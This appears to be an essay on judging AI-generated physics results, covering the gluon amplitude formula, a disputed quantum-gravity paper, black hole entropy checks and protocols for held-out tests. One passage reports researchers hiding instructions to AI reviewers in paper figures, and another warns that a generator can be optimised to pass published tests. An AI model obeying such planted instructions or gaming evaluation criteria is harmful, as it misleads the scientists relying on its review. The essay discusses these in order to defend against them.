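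In February 2026 Alfredo Guevara, Alex Lupsasca, David Skinner, Andrew Strominger and Kevin Weil posted a preprint called *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*. A scattering amplitude is a number whose squared size gives the probability of a particular collision between particles. The preprint concerns the amplitude for n gluons, one of which spins in the opposite sense to the others relative to its direction of motion. Physicists had long assumed that the leading contribution to this amplitude, the tree amplitude, was zero. Guevara and his colleagues found exceptions when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. This alignment requires momenta that are complex numbers, or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so no experiment will observe the exceptions.

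The physicists had calculated the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand, but the expressions were complicated. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a simpler formula for any number of gluons. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), a more powerful internal model proved the formula in 12 hours, and the physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution and checking it by hand.

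Agreement with the hand calculations was weak evidence for the formula, because the formula was devised to simplify those same results. NDTV's *ChatGPT Spends 12 Hours Reasoning To Derive New Physics Formula* quotes the preprint on two further checks. One used the Berends–Giele recursion, which splits the gluons into smaller groups and joins the groups through the theory's basic three- and four-gluon interactions. Repeating these steps from single gluons determines the amplitude for every n. A formula that satisfies the recursion and has the right starting values is therefore correct for every n, including cases nobody has worked out separately.

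The other check tested the formula against the soft theorem, according to which the amplitude for n gluons approaches the amplitude for n − 1 gluons multiplied by a known factor as one gluon's energy goes to zero. A wrong formula could pass this check if its error vanished whenever a gluon's energy went to zero. The soft theorem also follows from the theory of gluons, so any formula that satisfies the recursion must satisfy the theorem too. The check was still useful because it uses a different calculation, which could have revealed a mistake in the proof.

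These checks settled whether the formula was right because the question was purely mathematical. The formula is right if it follows from the accepted theory, whether or not gluons in nature ever behave this way. The researchers also reported extending the result to gravitons with GPT-5.2's help. Tree amplitudes for gravitons follow from Einstein's theory, so physicists can check them in a similar way without knowing the correct quantum theory of gravity.

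A later calculation also had an independent check available. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had calculated a six-particle amplitude to nine loops (the ninth level of quantum corrections) in a highly symmetric relative of the theory of gluons. Woit's blog post *Some HEP-TH News* puts the cost at one to two thousand dollars and reports that the physicist Lance Dixon had techniques that could validate the result. Woit adds that Claude appears to have used known methods.

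### A condition that answers a different question

In late 2025 the physicist Steve Hsu announced that he had published the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from a language model, GPT-5. The article, in *Physics Letters B*, is about whether quantum mechanics could be slightly nonlinear without violating special relativity. In a nonlinear version, the law that governs how a state changes would depend on the state itself, which it does not in ordinary quantum mechanics.

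GPT-5 suggested using a method that Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger developed in the 1940s. The method advances the quantum state a little at a time, at one place after another. If two steps are too far apart for light to travel from one to the other, observers in relative motion can disagree about which came first, so the final state must not depend on their order. The article turns this requirement into a condition for modified theories.

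Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, had no reason to doubt the article's mathematics, but argued that its condition tests the wrong thing. In *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he explains that the condition detects *nonlocal* changes, in which events at one place depend directly on the state at another. It rejects such changes whether they are linear or nonlinear, and misses nonlinear changes that are local. Yet Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski showed in 1990 that nonlinear changes can allow faster-than-light signals.

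Suppose Alice and Bob share many pairs of particles whose spins are always opposite. If Alice measures her particles along the vertical, half of Bob's point up and half point down. If she measures at 45 degrees, half of Bob's point along that direction and half point the opposite way. In ordinary quantum mechanics, Bob cannot tell these two mixtures apart.

A nonlinear law could then turn each spin around the vertical axis, clockwise if it points partly up and anticlockwise if it points partly down. Vertical spins would not change, but the two tilted spins would turn in opposite directions and, after a quarter turn, both lean towards the same side. If Bob measured along that side, he would get "yes" 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if Alice had chosen the vertical. He could therefore learn her choice before light could have reached him.

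This law uses only the state of Bob's own particle, so the order of steps at distant places makes no difference and the law satisfies a condition of the kind Oppenheim describes. Such a condition leaves out Alice's measurement, which the faster-than-light signal depends on. If Oppenheim is right, a recovery test that applied the article's condition to a simple case with a known answer would have exposed the problem.

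Hsu replied in a comment that a nonlinear theory by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran fails the article's condition, although they believe the theory escapes Gisin and Polchinski's argument. The condition might therefore be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks, and Hsu thought the question worth revisiting with the methods of quantum field theory. His reply mainly answers Oppenheim's earlier complaint that the result was already known. But if Kaplan and Rajendran's theory is local, its failure would count against the claim that the condition misses local theories. Working through the theory in detail could settle much of the dispute.

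Two other AI models, Gemini 3.0 and GPT-5.1, did not notice that the condition did not fit the question. Oppenheim reports that Gemini called the article a breakthrough until he pointed out the earlier work. GPT-5.1 did recognise that the article made no new contribution. A commenter on Woit's *Theoretical Physics Slop* observed that five pages of correct mathematics on an obscure topic used to be a reliable sign that the author was an expert who understood it.

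### A quantum theory of gravity from light cones

Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford University and OpenAI, makes a much larger claim with a quantum theory of gravity. Chandrasekaran worked with GPT-6 Astra over many months and used about 400 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

The theory describes a *causal diamond*, the region of spacetime that a signal can pass through on its way from one event to a chosen later event. Its boundary consists of two cones of light rays that meet at a closed surface called the corner. Einstein's equations constrain the data that one can choose on these cones. Chandrasekaran first solves the constraints classically, which leaves some data at the corner and two free functions along each light ray that describe gravitational waves. He then turns these quantities into quantum operators. Ciambelli and Klinger had presented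 a related construction in July, in *Quantization of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces* (2026). It quantizes each light-like surface separately and then glues the surfaces together at their shared corner.

The main recovered result is the Bekenstein–Hawking formula for the entropy of a black hole. In units where the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant are 1, it is

S = A/(4Għ)

where A is the area of the horizon. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that a black hole of mass M has the temperature ħ/(8πGM). Adding energy dM at temperature T raises the entropy by dM/T, and summing these increases gives 4πGM²/ħ. The horizon's area is 16πG²M², so this equals A/(4Għ). For a black hole with the Sun's mass, S is about 10⁷⁷. If entropy measures the number of microscopic states, as it does for a gas, the black hole has roughly e^S of them.

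Chandrasekaran's derivation has four steps:

1. In Einstein's theory, the quantity K = A/(8πG) generates boosts at the corner. A boost is a change from one observer's view to that of another who is moving relative to the first.
2. A boost by an imaginary amount acts as a rotation. A full turn around the corner gives a state of area A the weight exp(−2πK/ħ), which equals exp(−A/4Għ).
3. Dividing each weight by their sum, Z, gives probabilities. The entropy of these probabilities is the average of A/(4Għ) plus ln Z.
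4. For a large black hole, ln Z grows only as the logarithm of the area, so the first term dominates.

The factor of a quarter is thus 2π divided by 8π. The 8π comes from Einstein's theory and the 2π from a full turn, so neither number depends on how gravity behaves at very short distances.

In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Oppenheim (2026) objects that the paper does not count microscopic states but relies on an older argument of this kind. The fourth step involves the number of states, but Chandrasekaran infers that number from the weights and the assumption that the average area grows in proportion to the largest area allowed in the diamond. If there were only about exp(A/8Għ) states of area A, multiplying by the weight would leave exp(−A/8Għ), so the smallest areas would dominate and the average would stay tiny. The average can grow as he assumes only if the number of states grows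 roughly as exp(A/4Għ), which is what a microscopic count is supposed to establish. His expansion around an ordinary black hole supports the assumption, but it also uses Einstein's theory.

### The logarithmic correction

Chandrasekaran also recovers the next term in the entropy, which is proportional to the logarithm of the area. For a black hole with the Sun's mass, this term adds about 420 to an entropy of 10⁷⁷, so no one is likely to measure it.

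The term comes from quantum fluctuations of gravitons near the black hole. Their contribution contains a coefficient, 53/45, that physicists have known for decades. Chandrasekaran takes several copies of the black hole's interior and compares joining them in a ring with closing each one separately. Everything cancels except a contribution from the corner. Writing s for A/(4Għ), he gets

(53/45) × (8π × 8π)/(4π)² × ½ ln s = (106/45) ln s

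for a spherical corner. His entropy for black holes of varying mass has an extra ½ ln s, which disappears when he fixes the mass. The result, about 2.36 ln s, agrees with the one that the physicist Ashoke Sen obtained in 2012 by treating time as imaginary.

Sen expands around a black hole in equilibrium, while Chandrasekaran treats only the boost at the corner as a rotation and works with a surface where outgoing light momentarily stops spreading, which can lie inside a black hole that is still forming. Because the two derivations differ in these ways, their agreement is a useful check on Chandrasekaran's formalism.

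But both coefficients come from the same low-energy gravitons. A theory with the same massless particles should give the same logarithm, whatever happens at short distances. Adding photons, which Chandrasekaran's theory leaves out, would change the coefficient from about 2.36 to 2.21. The agreement is therefore little evidence that the new description of short distances is correct, although a mismatch would have revealed an error in the calculation or a conflict with low-energy gravity.

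The target had also been in print for 14 years. Anyone doing the calculation would have had a reason to look for a mistake if they got a different number, and might have stopped looking once they got the expected one. There is no evidence that this hid an error, but it makes the match less informative than a prediction of an unknown number would have been.

### How string theory and loop quantum gravity fared

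Two older approaches to quantum gravity have tried to count the states directly. In 1996 Strominger, who later worked on the gluon formula, and Cumrun Vafa did this in string theory for certain black holes with electric-type charges in five dimensions. In a closely related case with whole-number charges Q₁, Q₅ and N, the area formula gives

S = 2π√(Q₁Q₅N)

String theorists count the ways a collection of strings and *branes*, which are objects with more dimensions than a string, can carry the same charges. When the charges are large, the logarithm of that number is also 2π√(Q₁Q₅N), with no adjustable parameter.

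This is better evidence than a derivation from the area alone, because the count does not use the horizon. But it relies on supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between particles of matter and force. The theorists count states where gravity is too weak to form a black hole, and supersymmetry keeps the relevant count the same as gravity becomes stronger. They have no equally exact count for an ordinary black hole without charge. For several supersymmetric black holes, Sen and his colleagues found that string theory also gives the logarithmic term expected from low-energy gravity. Both methods gave a coefficient of 0 in one family of theories and −4 in another.

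Loop quantum gravity describes space as a network, and each line of the network that crosses a horizon adds to its area. In the simplest version, each crossing has two possible states and adds 4√3πγGħ, where γ is a free parameter of the theory. The number of crossings is the area divided by this amount, so the entropy is

S = A ln 2/(4√3πγGħ)

This is proportional to the area for any γ, but it equals A/(4Għ) only if γ is ln 2/(√3π), or about 0.127. More complete counts put γ at about 0.24 or 0.27, depending on which states they include. Loop theorists chose γ to produce the factor of 1/4, so matching that factor was a calibration. Using the same γ for other kinds of black hole is a further test. In 2012 Eugenio Bianchi obtained the factor of 1/4 for any value of γ, but his argument used boosts at the horizon, as Chandrasekaran's does.

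The logarithmic term is harder to adjust. Loop calculations usually give it a coefficient of −3/2, although the value depends on which states are counted. Sen's coefficient of 106/45 includes black holes with any angular momentum. Counting only those with none lowers it by 3/2 to about 0.86, which is still positive. Sen concluded in 2012 that the low-energy result seemed to disagree with the one from loop quantum gravity. The two calculations may not count the same thing, because the loop calculation usually covers only the horizon and Sen's includes fluctuations around it. If they do count the same thing, loop quantum gravity has failed a recovery test, and adjusting its free parameter cannot remove the disagreement.

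Sen's test is informative when a theory counts its states independently of low-energy gravity. Chandrasekaran's calculation agrees with Sen's number but does not provide such a count.

### Recovering Einstein's equations

The semiclassical Einstein equations are Einstein's equations with corrections from quantum fluctuations. To derive them, Chandrasekaran starts with a state concentrated around one smooth spacetime, so that quantum uncertainties shrink as ħ goes to zero. The averages then follow the classical equations of motion. He also requires that shifting the fields inside the region leave the quantum amplitudes unchanged. Physicists derive a theory's equations from a quantity called the action. In the classical limit, his requirement makes the action stationary, meaning that small changes in the fields do not alter it to first order. Because he built the theory from Einstein's, this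 condition yields Einstein's equations.

The first quantum correction arises because Einstein's equations are nonlinear. As in Ehrenfest's theorem, the average of a nonlinear expression differs from the expression evaluated at the average. If h is the fluctuation around the average metric ḡ, the equation becomes

E(ḡ) + ⟨E₂(h, h)⟩ = 0

up to terms of order ħ². Here E(ḡ) = 0 is Einstein's equation, and E₂ is its quadratic part. Gravitons can therefore curve spacetime even if their average amplitude is zero.

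String theory leads to Einstein's equations without assuming them. Chandrasekaran starts from Einstein's action, so recovering the equations is weaker evidence. The theory must still recover them, because turning a classical theory into a quantum one does not guarantee that the classical theory will reappear. Loop quantum gravity, for example, also starts from Einstein's theory, and whether it has the right classical limit is still an open problem.

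Oppenheim doubts that Chandrasekaran has met the requirement, because the argument uses a Hamiltonian operator that the paper never constructs. The Hamiltonian determines how a state changes with time. There is a classical formula for it, but in quantum theory the order of the factors matters. For a particle with position x and momentum p, the classical expression x²p² could become xp²x or ½(x²p² + p²x²), which differ by ħ². For one particle, that difference vanishes in the classical limit. But a gravitational field has infinitely many variables, so such differences can add up to infinity. Someone therefore has to show that a suitable operator exists.

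The recovery also covers only empty spacetime. This includes collisions between black holes, and detectors have measured the gravitational waves from many of them. But the theory does not yet describe how a planet or a star produces gravity, so it cannot recover Newton's law for two lumps of matter.

The black hole entropy, its logarithmic correction and the low-energy equations all depend on Einstein's action and its gravitons, so they are far from three independent successes.

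Chandrasekaran also calculates an amplitude for creating and then annihilating pairs of gravitons. It contains the sum of exp(−2ik/s)/k² over all whole numbers k, where larger k means a shorter wavelength and s is now the corner's area divided by 4Għ. Each term has size 1/k², so the sum is finite. Expanding each term in powers of Newton's constant before adding produces a part proportional to 1/k, and the sum of these parts grows without limit. He concludes that the infinity comes from expanding before adding. The result could be important, but it does not recover an established one, because there is no accepted finite value to compare it with.

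### Does the proof of finiteness assume its conclusion?

The entropy calculation requires a finite trace, meaning that the weights of all the allowed states add up to a finite number. Chandrasekaran presents the finite trace as a result, but Oppenheim says the proof assumes it.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a diamond of limited size has infinitely many independent states. Because the diamond's area is limited, infinitely many of these states would have almost the same area. A boost would affect those states almost identically, and measurements on them would hardly change. But a boost should change the correlation between gravitons on opposite sides of the corner, reducing it by about 21 per cent for a boost of size 1. Chandrasekaran arranges the infinite set of states so that every partial sum has the wrong sign to reproduce this change, and concludes that the set must be finite.

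The argument relies on a gluing rule. If one cuts the region in two, the contributions of all the states on the cut must add up to the amplitude for the uncut region. Each allowed state contributes at least a fixed positive weight w. If the weights have a finite total Z, there can be at most Z/w states, and the argument about gravitons is unnecessary. If the total is infinite, a sum with positive and negative terms can depend on the order of addition, so the rule may have no definite meaning. Oppenheim's objection therefore seems right unless Chandrasekaran can justify the gluing rule without already knowing that the trace is finite.

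Chandrasekaran justifies the rule by *diffeomorphism invariance*, the principle that physical results do not depend on how one labels points in spacetime. Einstein's theory has this symmetry, but a classical symmetry can fail in the quantum theory. Oppenheim objects that the paper imposes the symmetry as an axiom without showing that the axioms are consistent or that any theory satisfies them. Consistency matters because any result, including finiteness, can be derived from contradictory axioms. In an appendix, Chandrasekaran does set out axioms and argue that his version of Einstein's theory satisfies them, so the dispute is partly about whether that argument is good enough.

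The earlier step of showing that a diamond of limited size has any states to count is incomplete by the paper's own account. Chandrasekaran estimates the probability that a suitable state fits, but describes part of this estimate as a heuristic in a footnote. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes this gap and that the theory does not yet offer anything to measure.

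### The paper's reception

Oppenheim also objects to solving Einstein's restrictions before quantizing. Different ways of solving them will probably lead to different quantum theories. Imposing the restrictions after quantizing may give yet another result, and the paper does not check whether the two approaches agree. He considers the classical part of the calculation sound.

To check his assessment, he asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this approach and judge how the paper deals with them.

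| How the paper deals with the obstacle, according to the agents | Number |
|---|---|
| Solves it | 1 |
| Sidesteps it | 7 |
| Assumes it away | 6 |
| Does not mention it | 7 |

The one solved obstacle was minor, and the solution was a standard trick. Oppenheim writes that he knows the subject well enough to be confident that the paper has not established its claims, but that he has not checked every detail of the agents' work. The total of 21 is therefore a rough guide. Minor and fatal problems count equally towards it, and an obstacle that a paper does not mention may not affect its construction. Oppenheim's specific objections to the trace and the Hamiltonian are stronger evidence. He works on a competing theory of gravity, which gives him both relevant expertise and a stake in the outcome.

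In *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), a post on the blog atdotde, the physicist Robert Helling discusses the paper with Claude. He first asks how the theory can begin with a causal diamond if the metric, which determines the paths of light, is uncertain. Claude answers that the theory fixes only how the pieces of the boundary join, and that the boundary's placement depends on the metric because it must follow light rays. This explains how to define the diamond for each classical spacetime but does not show that the quantum theory built from all of them exists. Helling concludes that the paper has important issues to address before anyone can declare quantum gravity solved.

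Woit dismissed the paper as "worthless slop" in the comments on *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post mainly about OpenAI's work on other quantum theories. He gave no technical objection, but said he had seen thousands of papers with similar claims that did not work out. That is a reason to start with low confidence, but it doesn't show that this derivation fails. Another commenter said the paper was clearly written and explained its main ideas well.

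Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports further reactions. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer complained that the paper contains no testable hypotheses and overlaps with many earlier ideas. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was struck by how much work it contains, which he thought would have taken years before AI.

Chandrasekaran does not appear to have replied publicly to these criticisms. In October, before the paper came out, he described how he uses AI in his research on black holes. According to Exame, he said the scientist chooses the question and the physical assumptions, and that deciding whether a result is legitimate or relevant takes human judgement, especially when formal tools cannot verify it.

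## How can the test be made harder to pass by accident or by design?

Evaluators can make a pass more informative by restricting what a theory's producer can adjust and what the producer knows about the tests. This matters more now that software can search for theories with a chosen limit. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes particle physics work in which a program starts from the equations that should hold at low energies and looks for high-energy theories that lead to them. Every theory such a search returns has the required limit, so having that limit is no evidence for any of them.

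### Fixing the theory before choosing the tests

The simplest precaution is to get the whole theory in writing, including the mapping and the value of every constant, before naming the tests. The producer then can't redefine temperature after learning which gas law the theory has to match. But a generator could still try 10,000 theories against a physics textbook in private beforehand and submit only one that passed.

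Evaluators can make the test harder to pass by drawing the tests at random from a long list of established results. To pass reliably, the theory has to be right about nearly the whole list. Twenty random tests would rule out most theories that are wrong about a tenth of the results, but if a theory is wrong about only a hundredth, it takes 299 tests to bring its chance of passing below 5 per cent.

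Falling stones, cannonballs and satellites all test the same law, so evaluators should group such results on the list and draw from the groups. They also can't draw a measurement that nobody has made, so Whitehead's theory of gravity would probably have passed any draw from a list compiled in 1922.

### Asking for the first correction

A theory that matches an old law in a limit should also match the first measured departure from that law. The three formulas of 1905 for the electron's mass all gave the ordinary value at low speed, but their first corrections differed. A correction is harder to match by luck because the old law does not contain it. This test does not help when the correction is too small to measure, as with the logarithmic term in a black hole's entropy, or when rival theories share it.

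A correction also counts for little if the producer can adjust it to fit. As The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* recounts, astronomers had attributed the unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, whose mass and distance they could choose to fit. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens as 1/r^2.00000016 rather than 1/r². This keeps nearly all of Newton's successes and gives the right figure for Mercury, but Hall used that figure, his only new result, to set the exponent, his only free parameter, so he had no new result left to test the proposal.

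Hall's law could still fail elsewhere. It turns every orbit by the same extra angle, about a tenth of a second of arc per revolution. The Moon circles the Earth 1,337 times a century, so under Hall's law its orbit should turn by an extra 140 seconds of arc in that time. Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion ruled this out in 1903.

In general relativity, the extra turn in each orbit, in radians, is

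6πGM/[c²a(1 − e²)]

where M is the Sun's mass, a is the planet's mean distance and e measures how elongated the orbit is. Astronomers and physicists had measured all of these quantities in other ways. For Mercury, GM/c² is 1.48 kilometres, a is 57.9 million kilometres and e is 0.206, which gives 0.1035 seconds of arc per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43.0, with nothing adjusted. The formula also gives a different angle for each planet, about 3.8 seconds of arc a century for the Earth, where Hall's law gives 10.

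Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) calls the Mercury result a very good "postdiction" but adds that physicists still wanted a prediction. General relativity also predicted that starlight passing the Sun bends twice as much as a Newtonian estimate implies, and astronomers confirmed this during the eclipse of 1919. No one can fit a theory to a measurement that does not exist yet. But an experiment to test a new prediction may be out of reach, as it is for most theories of quantum gravity, or a rival theory may predict the same result, as Whitehead's does for the bending of light.

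### Why a spin-2 particle leads to Einstein's equations

General relativity has so little room for adjustment partly because the graviton has spin 2, unlike the photon, which has spin 1. In 1964 the physicist Steven Weinberg worked out what relativity requires of a massless spin-2 particle.

Suppose several particles collide, and particle i, with energy and momentum pᵢ, can emit a low-energy graviton with strength fᵢ. The equations for the graviton include some unphysical forms of vibration as well as its two real ones. The unphysical ones have to cancel, because otherwise observers in relative motion would disagree about the probability of the collision. They cancel only if

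sum of fᵢpᵢ before the collision = sum of fᵢpᵢ after it

Energy and momentum are conserved, so the sums of pᵢ alone are equal before and after the collision. Since the particles can fly apart at many angles, both equations can hold in every collision only if all the fᵢ are the same. Gravity must therefore act on every kind of particle with the same strength in proportion to its energy and momentum, which leaves a single constant, G. For a photon, the same argument requires only that the total electric charge stay the same, so each kind of particle can have its own charge.

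Gravitons carry energy too, so they must attract one another with this same strength. That attraction has its own energy, which seems to require an endless series of corrections. In 1970 Stanley Deser wrote the equations in a form where the series stops after one step, and obtained Einstein's equations.

The argument assumes special relativity, a single massless spin-2 particle and local interactions, and it keeps only the terms that matter most at low energies. In 2008 Thanu Padmanabhan objected that Deser's derivation also needs assumptions that do not follow from the particle alone. Deser defended the derivation in 2010.

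If the argument is right, any theory that contains such a particle must get gravity right at long distances, so it could not, for instance, make lead fall slightly faster than aluminium. A theory that produces the particle from unrelated assumptions, as string theory does, has therefore passed a demanding test. But equal rates of fall, Mercury's orbit and the bending of light then count as one success, because they all follow from the particle.

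### Can AI models do the recalculation?

Someone independent of the producer should calculate the limits and corrections. For a long theory this used to require scarce experts, but AI models can now do much of the work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them with web search, at an average cost of less than three dollars each, and 46 without it. Several of its answers looked wrong until the specialists found mistakes in their own solutions.

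Most of the problems require applying a known method to a new case, as taking a limit usually does. The one Astra missed requires identifying the differential equation that produced a given curve, so it is closer to finding a theory than to testing one. Without web access, Astra also rejected two solvable problems as impossible. An evaluator could mistake such an answer for proof that a theory has no proper limit.

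Wrong answer keys are also a problem for these tests. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, physicists reviewed 250 answers that AI models had supposedly got wrong on physics tests, and only 12 contained a physics error. When a recalculation disagrees with the accepted result, evaluators should check both.

### When the checkers share a mistake

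Agreement between several models is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same errors. In one of Chandra and colleagues' problems, about black holes in four dimensions, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used formulas from a paper on five dimensions without adapting them. None of the other four models in the study solved the problem that Astra missed. If the models failed independently, at the rates they showed with web access, this would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. A problem that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others, so adding more models may not help with the hardest problems.

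Using separate agents does not remove shared assumptions. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, a newsletter on AI in science, summarises Yue Shen's account of a protein design competition. Shen's team assigned one AI agent to review the others' work. The reviewer helped but could not guarantee correct results, because the agents shared assumptions. MoltJournal, a preprint server for AI agents, therefore tries to draw its reviewers from different model families.

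The same model may both produce the work and check it. In Woit's *AI and Chiral Fermions*, the physicist Nathaniel Craig describes how he and his colleagues proposed tests of a new method, and the model Astra, which had led the proof, carried them out. One of the tests was verification in Lean, which does not depend on Astra's judgement, but a numerical test has no such safeguard.

A producer could also try to influence the checker. Torres also reports cases in which researchers hid instructions to AI reviewers in the figures of published papers. Evaluators can reduce this risk by retyping the equations and the mapping and giving the checkers only those, without the producer's derivation or the expected answer. They can also, without warning, give the checkers altered theories, such as a version of relativity that gives mv² for the kinetic energy of a slow body, and count how many the checkers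 catch. The more the checkers miss, the less trust a pass from them deserves.

People still have to decide which results count as established, over what domain, and whether a mapping is reasonable. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research, after someone has built a theory and found the right questions to ask of it. They found that current agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard.

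In Nguyen's *Physics Is All You Need?*, a physicist spent 12 working days supervising Claude as it wrote a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. Claude resolved ten of the 15 recorded problems alone, and the program's results matched those of an established program to about 1 per cent. This comparison is valuable because other people wrote the older program, but it could not reveal a mistake in the physics that both programs share.

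### Models that have not read the answer

Evaluators can't easily hold out a published result from an AI model trained on most of the literature. Turning off web access doesn't solve the problem. Chandra and colleagues found that it made little difference, and conclude from this that the models have memorised many of the formulas. Evaluators can use results published after the model's training data ends, though few established results are that recent. *InquiTree* (2026) does this in a test based on 30 papers, and found that agents faltered on problems that were new to them.

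An easier approach is to prompt a modern model to use only knowledge available before a certain year. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives such a prompt, which also instructs the model to ignore later facts "even if they seem obvious or intuitive". But the later knowledge is still in the model, and may guide its choice of theory even if its answer never mentions a later discovery.

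A stricter method is to train a model only on text from before a discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a model trained only on knowledge up to 1911 could find general relativity. Several small models of this kind now exist, including *GPT-1905*, which was trained on about 40 billion tokens from books and newspapers published before 1905. Its training text covers Lorentz's electron theory but not special relativity, so every precise measurement of fast electrons would be a held-out result.

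Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of a related model included some text from after 1900, and its developer trained a stricter one. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking about 2,344 historical events and counts a correct answer about a later event as a leak. But a correct answer about an earlier event may also come from a modern account in the training data.

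Another check measures whether a model assigns lower probability to accounts of years after its training cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies it to a model of classical Chinese whose training text ends in 1840. The model did assign lower probability to accounts of later years, but so did other models trained on old texts, including one whose training data contained some of the annals used in the test. The result was therefore weak evidence that the cutoff had worked.

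Unlike someone in 1900, the people who design these experiments know which puzzles turned out to matter. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, for example, describes a model trained to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

Shalyt and colleagues suggest another option, artificial worlds whose hidden laws appear in no book. Both kinds of experiment test the theory generator rather than a particular theory, but they could show how often the generator's wrong theories pass, which is the hardest number to estimate in Bayes' rule. If a generator produced 100 theories that recovered everything known in 1911, or everything measured so far in an artificial world, researchers could count how many of them are refuted by later measurements. The pass rate for wrong theories might be different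 for today's unsolved problems.

### Textbook disturbances in a weather model

Evaluators can also create situations that were never in the training data but have known answers. In 2024 the atmospheric scientists Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam did this with Pangu-Weather, a neural network trained on decades of weather records. Accurate forecasts could not show whether the model had learned how the atmosphere works or only which patterns tend to follow one another, so Hakim and Masanam started it from average conditions, which no real day has, and added disturbances whose effects textbooks describe.

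A steady source of heat in the tropics produced the expected winds and waves. When Hakim and Masanam disturbed only the pressure pattern, the winds came into balance with it in about six hours. Patches of low pressure over the Atlantic grew into hurricanes, but only if they were deep enough and the air did not start out completely dry. Hakim and Masanam concluded that the network had learned realistic physics.

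Researchers later found limits to this. Massimo Bonavita reported in 2024 that forecasts from such networks blurred small-scale weather and were less physically consistent than those from conventional models. In 2025 Qiang Sun and colleagues retrained another network, FourCastNet, after removing every tropical cyclone of category 3 or above from its training data. It forecast ordinary weather about as well as before but could not forecast category 5 storms. Versions trained on data that included strong storms in other oceans did somewhat better.

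A random sample of days would have contained hardly any category 5 storms, so a test on it would have missed the failure. Evaluators should therefore withhold some entire kinds of phenomena from a new theory, as well as scattered measurements.

### Criteria that physicists could agree on

Physicists could publish the tests that any new theory should pass before the next one appears. Oppenheim argues that they need such criteria because nothing in physics does what Lean does for mathematics. With Tobias Osborne and Danielle Loader, he has written up methods for separating sound results from slop in *How to train your slop cannon*. His own blog post offers three quick checks for a theory of quantum gravity:

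- Does it get the right black hole entropy by counting microscopic states?
- Does it have the symmetry of general relativity?
- Does it turn into general relativity in the classical limit?

He would also like researchers to list the known obstacles to their own approaches in public, as he has done for his.

The third check is closest to a recovery test. The first check isn't based on a measurement, so failing it would be a reason to doubt a theory but wouldn't refute it. The first check also needs a rule about free parameters, since loop quantum gravity gets the right entropy by adjusting one.

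Published criteria make it harder for a producer to choose only favourable tests, but a generator can be optimised to meet them. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* notes that AI agents working on theoretical physics have no reliable feedback signal. Developers may be tempted to use the agreed tests as that signal, but a test used as a reward is no longer held out. A sensible compromise is to publish the kinds of test and draw the specific cases later.

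*Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (Fleming, Hackett and colleagues, 2026) calls for shared benchmarks and a common record of how AI agents approach problems, including their failures and the corrections people made. If producers had to contribute to such a record, evaluators could see how many theories a generator had tried before one passed.

### A protocol for an unfamiliar theory of gases

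Suppose an AI model proposes a theory that describes a gas as a network of links and never mentions molecules. Its equation for one mole is

PV = χ(1 + B/V + …)

where χ is an unfamiliar quantity and B depends on χ and on the kind of gas. The theory has two free parameters for each gas, which affect only B and the smaller terms after it.

The producer first fixes the theory and the mapping from its symbols to measurements. P is the pressure gauge reading, V is the measured volume, and χ is a constant times the temperature in kelvins. The producer sets that constant to 8.314 joules per kelvin from one measurement of helium at 0 °C and uses the same value for every gas.

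People or models independent of the producer then calculate three known limits.

| Established result | What goes to zero | Required value |
|---|---|---|
| The gas law | The gas's density divided by its density as a liquid | PV = 3,102 joules for a mole of argon at 100 °C |
| Heat needed to warm the gas | The same ratio | 12.5 joules per mole per degree for both helium and argon |
| Leakage through a tiny hole | The width of the hole divided by the mean free path | Helium escapes 3.16 times as fast as argon |

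The mean free path is the average distance a molecule travels between collisions. Experimenters can calculate it from how easily the gas flows, so the new theory doesn't have to contain molecules. The speed of sound in helium follows from the first two results and the gas's density, so it would not be a fourth test.

The held-out correction is B for argon at a third temperature. The measured values of B, about −48 cubic centimetres per mole at 200 kelvins and −1 at 400, set argon's two free parameters. The evaluators then draw the third temperature at random from those with published measurements. Suppose they get 100 kelvins, where the measured value is about −184.

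A wrong theory can easily fail at this point. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals proposed an equation in which B equals b − a/(RT), where a and b are constants for each gas. His equation, together with the molecular theory behind it, has all three limits. Fitted to argon at 200 and 400 kelvins, it gives a B of −142 at 100 kelvins instead of −184. At atmospheric pressure, the predicted pressure is then wrong by about half a per cent, which a good gauge can detect.

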